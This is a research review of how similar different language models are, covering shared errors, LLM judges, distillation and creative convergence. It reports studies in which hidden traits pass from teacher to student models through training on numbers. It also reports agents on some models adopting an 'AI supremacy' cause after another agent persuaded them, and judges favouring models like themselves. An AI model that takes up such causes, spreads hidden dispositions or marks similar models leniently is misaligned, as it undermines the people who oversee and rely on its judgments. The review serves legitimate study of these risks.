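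Narrowing was an advantage in the other task Wu and colleagues studied. On 100 easy programming problems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were more than twice as accurate as the average human entrant, and their programs tended to run faster. Their correct solutions used fewer algorithms, and a plagiarism detector found heavy overlap among the models' solutions but none among the human ones. Because the same process makes models both reliable and repetitive, a developer can't simply turn off the narrowing.

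### Distillation passes on hidden traits

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's output can also learn things that are not in the text, and called this subliminal learning. In their experiment, which later papers describe and repeat, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

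Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student's starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the general direction of the teacher's, so the student picks up the preference for owls too. They did not find the effect when the two models started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction and training on the numbers reproduces that shift in the student. For ten traits, a direction taken from one version of OLMo 3 also helped predict what another version had written, but this did not carry over between model families.

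Replications soon showed that the effect was unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank is roughly the number of directions in which it can change the model. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. In Llama 3.1, they found no effect at any rank.

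Feng and colleagues traced much of this pattern to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had not tuned it separately for each rank. When Feng and colleagues did, transfer fell as rank rose. After training on about 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. More lists strengthened the effect, and so did penalties meant to keep the student close to the original model. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary company should expect. But such add-ons and penalties are standard practice, and a company that uses them as a precaution could make the transfer stronger.

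The most important condition for shared substrates is a common base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small models whose starting weights, training data and size could be varied one at a time. Some transfer occurred in every combination, so none of these had to match, but the strength of transfer differed greatly. When the Pythia teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a control group, and the typical rise in probability among those students was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, only 19% exceeded every control student, and their typical rise was 0.8 points.

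Tang and colleagues also tried a closer form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as within one. Developers increasingly use this method, so a different base model may offer less protection than the experiments with numbers suggest. Most of these tests used models with 160 million parameters, far smaller than those that run commercial agents, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. Researchers have firmly established that hidden transfer can happen, but they know much less about how often it happens in commercial training or whether it passes on anything a customer would care about.

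Agents can also influence one another after training. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Weckbecker and others on subliminal influence, in which one agent shifts the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either noticing. The paper's own experiments test open persuasion. Six agents shared a programming project, and one was instructed to win the others over to a cause. The researchers counted an agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end. Agents on every model tested at least sometimes took up a benign cause such as whale welfare. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also took up the cause of AI supremacy, but those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped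 nearly all of the spread.

Here the behaviour spreads between agents rather than arising from a common cause, but the shared model still matters. If susceptibility depends on the model, a group of agents on one susceptible model has no member likely to resist. Mixing models does not always help. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) connected agents running on DeepSeek-R1 with others on GPT-4o-mini, and the mixed group still amplified its members' social biases, more than a group built on one of the models alone but less than a group built on the other.

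### What pulls models apart

Different rewards have the most direct effect. Suppose that the second model in the earlier example had instead learned from raters who preferred B to A by 1. Its probability of choosing A would fall from 0.4 to about 0.08, and the two models would agree only 15% of the time, far less than before training. Developers disagree in this way about some things, such as how much to flatter users or when to refuse a request, but much less about whether code should pass its tests.

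Some of these choices are in public documents. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Training on such documents should make models more alike where the documents agree, as they largely do on honesty, and less alike where they conflict. It is an open question how strong either effect is.

Private data can also make models less alike, especially when a company trains for one narrow purpose. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that must perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system can rely on shortcuts that would be useless elsewhere. They saw a small example in CLIP, a family of vision models trained with captions. These models resembled language models less after fine-tuning on the narrower task of labelling images.

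The context can change an agent's behaviour without further training. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to prefer wolves under instructions that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers, compared with about 1% when the instructions identified it as Qwen. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly found that agents with a task or identity of their own were harder to convert than idle ones. The context is also the easiest layer to vary, but its effect depends on the behaviour. In the book-review test, writing as a particular person closed only about 30% of the gap between Llama-2-chat and the human reviewers.

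## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can look for shared mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Most of these tests use multiple-choice exams, because a computer can mark them and public leaderboards already hold millions of answers. The tests cover models answering single questions, not agents at work, so they don't show how much tools, memory and different instructions would change the result.

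### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. One is run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It covers open models, and most of its questions have ten options. The other, Stanford's Helm, also includes proprietary models, and its questions have four options.

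Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If models chose among wrong answers at random |
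|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would produce.

For a task closer to real work, the researchers had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, for a total of 1,800 pairs. They rated 450 of these pairs by hand and subtracted the human rating from each model's. For two models from different companies, these differences typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that must come from errors in the human ratings, which shift both models' differences in the same direction. If the human errors were as large as each model's, the correlation would be 0.5 even if all the errors were independent.

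Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or used the same base architecture. On Hugging Face, each added about seven percentage points to the agreement rate, other things being equal. On Helm, a shared company added only two points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression implies that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for an average pair. A firm that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less varied errors than one that buys two mediocre models.

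This doesn't necessarily mean that accurate models work in similar ways. They answer the easy questions correctly, so their mistakes are on questions where one wrong answer is very plausible. If the leaderboard's answer is wrong, accurate models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, although some may be closer to the truth and therefore chosen more often by accurate models.

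Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. There were about 3,100 such questions, or 22% of the test. The two models differed on roughly four of them, so a customer who used both would probably have gained no variety. By comparison, two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the Google and Writer models are related, but agreement this close suggests either a common model or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records.

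Nearly all of these models are now out of date. The newest in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and a version of Claude Sonnet from October 2024. The percentages describe that generation, and newer models that make fewer mistakes could share a larger or smaller proportion of the mistakes they still make.

### Models that mark other models

Shared errors also distort the tests that developers use to compare models. Human marking is slow, so developers often have one model, called a judge, mark the answers of others. Kim and colleagues imitated this by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key.

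Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, another model is right on 70%, and both are wrong on 15%. Both are then right on 65%. If they choose the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong, the judge marks another 5% as correct and the model scores 70%, which happens to match its true accuracy. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the Helm average, the judge accepts a wrong answer on 9% of all questions and the score rises to 74%.

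In the real data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated models that were more accurate, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as a mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges more realistically and introduced a measure of similarity called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). An older measure, error consistency, counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, but CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model split 51% to 49% between two answers counts as similar to a model split 49% to 51% between the same two.

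For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA averages this over all the questions and compares it with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and each question has n options, then

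chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to the judge, based on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflected accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.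 For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

A judge from another company can also be too generous to a model that makes similar mistakes, so stopping a model from marking its own work is not enough. An agent that checks another agent's work may have the same weakness. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Their models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) are also several generations old.

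### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting avoids some problems with exams because nobody writes the wrong answers in advance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

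Because the models might have read about some of the events in training, Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. The average correlation barely changed. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single noisy oracle, and notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose events happen half the time, and two people who know nothing about them each toss their own coin to decide whether to forecast 20% or 80%. When an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and when it doesn't, both are too high. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.09, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. That matches the figure for Claude and Gemini,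 even though the two people's forecasts are independent. The models' forecasts did contain some information about the outcomes, and their errors may well have a common source, but the correlation can't establish that. The human range comes from separate research, and a fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

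*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a test in which models given the same market data and news made very different forecasts. Versions of GPT-5 made similar forecasts, but Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, which belong to the same family, differed more than all but one other pair. This is compatible with Spiro's figures, since the two coin-tossers also disagree half the time.

### What would independent models do?

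All these studies compare models with a baseline for how independent models would behave, and the main dispute is over what that baseline should be. The earlier example of the two invoice checkers showed that unrelated errors can coincide when some cases are harder than others. Suppose two models with nothing in common take an exam in which half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole exam |
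|---|---|---|---|
| Each model errs | 5% | 65% | 35% |
| Both err | 0.25% | 42.25% | 21.25% |

Both models err on 21% of questions, even though there is no connection between them. Their individual error rates of 35% would alone suggest about 12% (35% of 35%). In general, if two unrelated models are equally likely to err on any given question, the excess equals the variance of that probability across questions, here 0.09. Almost every exam will show an excess, because some questions are harder than others.

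CAPA does not correct for this. If the two models in the example choose among the wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they get a CAPA of 0.22.

Difficulty matters less for Kim and colleagues' main figures, which cover only questions that both models missed. Those figures depend on how tempting the wrong answers are, and exam writers include decoys on purpose. If three quarters of the models that miss a four-option question choose the same decoy, and the rest divide evenly between the other two wrong options, unrelated models will agree on 59% of the questions they both miss, almost exactly the Helm average.

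Some agreement may come from a preference for certain answer letters, regardless of what the answers say. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the question. The pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so the finding is mainly a warning about including weak models in such comparisons.

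*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* tested how much the choice of baseline matters, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) It used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams and which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

probability of a correct response = Φ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item so that the calculation could account for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. They checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than the formula predicted. The correlations were strongly positive without the difficulty term, but including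 it shrank them substantially and made some slightly negative.

A second experiment showed that this adjustment can also hide real similarity. The researchers trained 40 random forests, a type of program that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests alone, these near-copies seemed almost unrelated. The calculation had no other kind of program for comparison, so it classified whatever the forests got wrong as difficult. The similarity appeared once the researchers added other types of program. On Helm, OpenAI's models also looked independent until the researchers added models from other companies.

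The paper also proves that any pattern of right and wrong answers is compatible with independent models, provided the baseline allows questions enough hidden features. Data alone therefore can't settle the dispute. A researcher has to argue for a baseline and check whether other baselines give the same result, which they don't for Helm. The evidence of shared behaviour is stronger on Hugging Face, where the models formed two clusters that matched their origins (common contributors, model families or methods of development) rather than their strengths in particular subjects.

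*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, similarly adjusted for question difficulty, using 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498. After the adjustment, the median correlation between models' remaining errors was −0.018. Zinner takes this to suggest that most of the raw agreement came from hard questions rather than from a large hidden fault that the models share. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be included.

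The method largely ensures that result, though. The usual ways of fitting such a statistical model set each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers is close to the actual number. The AI models' departures from the prediction on any question then roughly cancel out, so pairs that err together less than predicted must offset pairs that do so more. The typical correlation should therefore be near zero even if every AI model had the same blind spot. The adjustment can show which AI models are unusually alike, but not how much all of them have in common.

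Zinner also gave ten models 1,500 new questions and found a small positive link (0.068) between the remaining errors of models from different families. In another test, severely conflicting instructions made models fail together about four times as often. The case was deliberately extreme, but it shows that a shared context can cause joint failures even if the models' ordinary errors are mostly separate.

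### Newer models

More recently, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models, including GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. They object that CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, when what matters for a backup is whether it fails along with the main system. They instead take all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and measure how often both models give the same wrong answer. To allow for decoys, they set the chance level by how often the other 36 models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question.

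On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, scores averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the two models were. Newer models evidently still make the same mistakes. But the chance level uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. If the two unrelated models in the example chose the same wrong answer 40% of the time when both erred, their score would be about 0.10.

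The differences between pairs are more informative, because all the models faced the same questions. Tieman and Markou estimated how similar two models were from their answers to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the exams. They used file compression, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. They also repeated the comparison with the characters scrambled, to remove the similarity that came only from using the same characters.

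Pairs whose writing was most alike by this measure had an average shared-error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for those least alike. After adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, the link was modest (a correlation of −0.22 between difference in writing and shared errors), but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. It also depends on the scrambling step, without which the compression measure showed a slight link in the opposite direction. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers was almost no help in predicting whether they would fail together. A buyer who compares two chatbots by talking to them could easily misjudge whether they make the same errors.

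### Where difficulty comes from

Adjusting for difficulty can hide errors that models share because they were trained on the same data. If the web repeats a false claim about a medicine far more often than the correction, every model trained on the web will tend to get questions about that claim wrong. The adjustment would attribute these errors to the inherent difficulty of the questions, although they come from the shared training data.

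There is some evidence that shared data leads models to make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that prediction systems trained on more of the same data reliably produced more similar outcomes for the people they judged. Results were mixed for systems that shared a base model. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four families of language models, when asked about 300 writing systems, departed from the expected answers in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. It attributes this to web text, arguing that the four have little else in common, but they also share the transformer architecture and similar post-training. The study is therefore better evidence that these departures have a common cause than that the cause is web text.

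Human exam results could help to separate the two kinds of difficulty. A question that people and models both find hard may just be hard, while one that only models get wrong suggests a gap in their training. The test is imperfect because models learn from human writing and may pick up people's mistakes. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT correlated strongly with the models' across subject areas (0.87), though there were only five areas.

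As with the invoices, a firm loses the same money whether both agents missed a fault because it was hard or because the agents were alike. The firm should directly measure how often both agents miss the same fault in its own work, which it can do without knowing whether their errors are independent. The cause matters when the firm chooses a remedy, because a differently trained model can help only with faults it is better at catching.

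Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, examined how often every model fails the same person. They tested 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the prompt changed. This is reassuring for an applicant who can try many firms, although the applicant's chances also depend on how firms compete, which Kim and colleagues simulated. It is less reassuring for a firm with two or three agents, because a mistake that one of the 50 models would have caught still gets through if the firm doesn't use that model.

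## How alike are different models when no answer is correct?

Much of the agreement between models on exams comes from the questions. Agents also do much work that has no correct answer, such as drafting a job advertisement, naming a product or deciding how bluntly to deliver bad news. If different models respond to such a request in the same way, it can't be because they all got the answer right. The request itself could still lead them to similar responses, so researchers need to know how similar the responses would be if the models had nothing in common.

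### Twenty-five models and one river

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, a dataset they called Infinity-Chat. They chose 100 of these requests and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness.

To compare the answers they used an embedding model, a network that gives texts with related meanings similar lists of numbers. If u and v are the lists for two answers, their similarity is

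cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …)/(|u||v|),

where |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's numbers. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A score of 0.81 does not mean that two answers have 81% of their ideas in common.

Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and later used other phrases in common. In the most widely discussed example, the models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

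Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed both the scores and the example. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is very low. But any two answers to the same request share a topic, and usually have a similar length and chatbot style, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took answers from 43 of the original study's models and sorted them by idea, once with a clustering program and once with a language model. They then measured similarity only between answers with different ideas.

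| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same request, same model | above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

The rows come from partly different models and requests, so the comparison is rough. The least similar pairs of models in the original study still scored about the same as answers that shared only the question, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored about 0.1 higher. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some real convergence remains, because answer pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. However, that ratio uses the original figures for repeated answers from a single model, so it is weak evidence of convergence between models. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the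 unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

The answers about time were more uniform than the plot suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. At that rate, two answers picked at random would both mention a river 81% of the time (0.902²). A mostly newer set of 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mentioned a river in 80.5% of answers. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it an unusually favourable example of similarity between models.

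People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after controlling for how the answers were structured. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found a similar pattern in fiction. A model's story was closer to a human story than to another model's in at most 3.9% of comparisons. Human stories, too, were usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. One explanation is that models write near the middle of the human range while people scatter around it. The small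 OLMo 7B models were a partial exception, as their stories were less similar to other models' stories.

These comparisons are the best evidence that models converge on open-ended tasks. They don't show which part of training is responsible. Post-training narrows a model's answers, but *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that a few sample metaphors or an assistant-style opening could bring out the convergence in models that had only been pre-trained.

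### How many different things a model will state

Models might agree on metaphors and still mention different facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from Copenhagen, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from free speech to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts. They used a language model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, then grouped the claims that had the same meaning. To measure variety they borrowed a formula that ecologists use for species:

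effective number of claims = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common claims count as 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of what a model states and the others 10% each, they count as only about 2.6.

GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, which is probably an underestimate. Newer models gave more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. This counts against the idea that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn from them. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and all models became more varied on average when they could use search results.

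This measures the range of each model's own claims. Two models could make the same 2,600 distinct claims, so the rise in variety doesn't show that models have become less alike. The Google comparison is also between one model and up to 40 web pages, most of them presumably by different writers. For a firm that uses several models, a more useful test would pool the models' claims and count how many each one adds.

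One result does suggest that the models share a slant. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues examined, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language. The claims didn't clearly match the local-language version more for any of the eight. The prompts were in English, which may explain part of this.

### Recognising a model by its writing

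Despite these similarities, a classifier can easily tell models apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on 10,000 answers from each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers repeated the test after removing different kinds of information from the text.

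| What the classifier saw | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The first three rows show how well a model can be recognised by its characteristic words and layout. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to write "according to the text". Sun and colleagues take the last three rows as evidence that the models also differ in meaning, since paraphrase and translation change the wording. That is reasonable, but a paraphrase also keeps the length of an answer, the order of its points and the amount of detail. A summary removes more of these, and accuracy was much lower on summaries, though still nearly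 three times the rate of guessing.

A classifier can tell models apart with high accuracy even when the differences between them are small. Suppose one model shows each of 25 unrelated habits in 60% of its answers and another shows each in 40%. A classifier that counts the habits will identify the right model about 85% of the time, and with 101 habits it will be right about 98% of the time. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites work in which classifiers could distinguish even models that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data, so a recognisable voice isn't evidence of a separate substrate.

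Sun and colleagues' experiments show that fine-tuning can easily change a model's voice. After they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, the classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Two vendors could therefore fine-tune the same model on different material and sell agents that sound very different. The experiments didn't test whether such agents would also have different blind spots.

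### Conflicts between values

Models differ most clearly in substance when a request sets two good principles against each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 such requests and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one request, a grieving user asks for a letter in the voice of their dead father. Three Claude models declined to write as the father, unlike most of the others.

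For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers used a model to place all 12 answers on the scale. The answers differed widely on more than 70,000 requests, nearly a quarter of the total. Claude models more often prioritised ethical responsibility, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. The models also differed on other values, such as business effectiveness, but not clearly by developer.

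Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to cause disagreement and rewrote many of them to push the model towards one side, so a quarter is not an estimate of how often models disagree in ordinary use. The measure also can't distinguish a lasting difference between two models from the variation in one model's answers when it is asked twice. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose model wrote the scales. The disagreements are still real, since writing the letter and declining to write it are different acts.

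Models agree more on more general moral questions. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten recent models from nine developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between acts that each involved care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. It converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Sanctity came last for all ten models, and authority came first for eight. But the preferences were mild. Authority averaged 1,019 points and sanctity 972, and on the usual Elo scale that 47-point gap means authority would be chosen over sanctity about 57% of the time. The order may also partly reflect the particular acts used, and people might rank the same acts the same way.

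It is less clear whether models' values converge as they become more capable. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred from models' choices how much they valued different outcomes, and reported that these valuations became more alike as models grew, which it called "utility convergence". A 2026 study points in the same direction, but only indirectly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 75 model configurations the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. It found that

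distance from human preferences ∝ (model size)^−0.10,

so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the average human view. If two models are each at distance D from that view, they can be at most 2D from each other. As D shrinks, they have less room to disagree, but they could still approach from opposite sides, and size explained only about half of the variation.

There is also evidence of lasting differences. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study of 51 models on the same dilemmas in which proprietary models tended to judge by consequences and open models more by duties. Neither of the 2026 papers directly measured whether the newest models' values are more alike than those of earlier models. These tests covered only single answers, and stated values may be a poor guide to what an agent does over a long task.

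### Style or ideas?

A common reading of these results is that models differ in style but not in ideas, and attempts to make models more creative give it some support. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective number of dimensions occupied by the embedded answers rose from about 44 to 120. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The most common idea made up a smaller share of answers, but many more answers were too unusual to classify, so the count may have missed some new ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers kept proposing much the same kinds of digital and technological solution.

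The reading fails for value conflicts, where models choose different actions. Style may also be less superficial than the reading implies, since models that wrote alike in Tieman and Markou's tests shared slightly more mistakes.

The apparent diversity of models is therefore partly real but uneven. Models differ most in wording and layout, and they differ in substance where their developers have trained them to set different priorities. They differ least in the first idea they produce for an open-ended request. A firm that asks three agents on different models for a marketing campaign may well get three documents that look different but share one idea. It is more likely to get real disagreement if it asks them whether to tell a customer about a minor fault.

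## Do many copies of one model act as many agents?

Copies of one model share every weight, so only their instructions, scaffold, context and the random choice of words can make them behave differently.

### Where copies differ

Random sampling makes copies act differently only when the model is unsure. Suppose 100 copies get the same message and each has to decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant with about 60 people in it. If the model gives "go" a probability of 0.6 and each copy draws separately, between 50 and 70 will usually turn up. They spread out as well as 100 strangers would, even though they share all their weights. If a rumour of free drinks raises the probability to 0.95, about 95 will go and the bar will be overcrowded, even though each copy still draws separately.

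This is a version of the El Farol problem, named after a real bar. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes earlier work in which attendance settled near the bar's capacity when simple agents used diverse, uncorrelated strategies.

More generally, if a model gives its possible choices probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two copies with identical input make the same choice with probability

agreement rate = p₁² + p₂² + …

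A model split 50–50 between two choices agrees with its copy half the time, and one split 90–10 agrees 82% of the time.

Small early differences can grow, because whatever an agent does becomes part of its context. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that received the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. They built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which shows that copies with identical instructions can end up doing different work. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned to a fixed part of the code, found 21, and only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The group processed about four times as much text and could search more widely, so the comparison doesn't show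 that the group was more efficient.

### The same situation, the same choice

Copies that start together with nothing to tell them apart are much more alike. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents came online at once to build a computer game. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code. They could have used almost any name, but 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would have chosen the same branch name at least 35% of the time.

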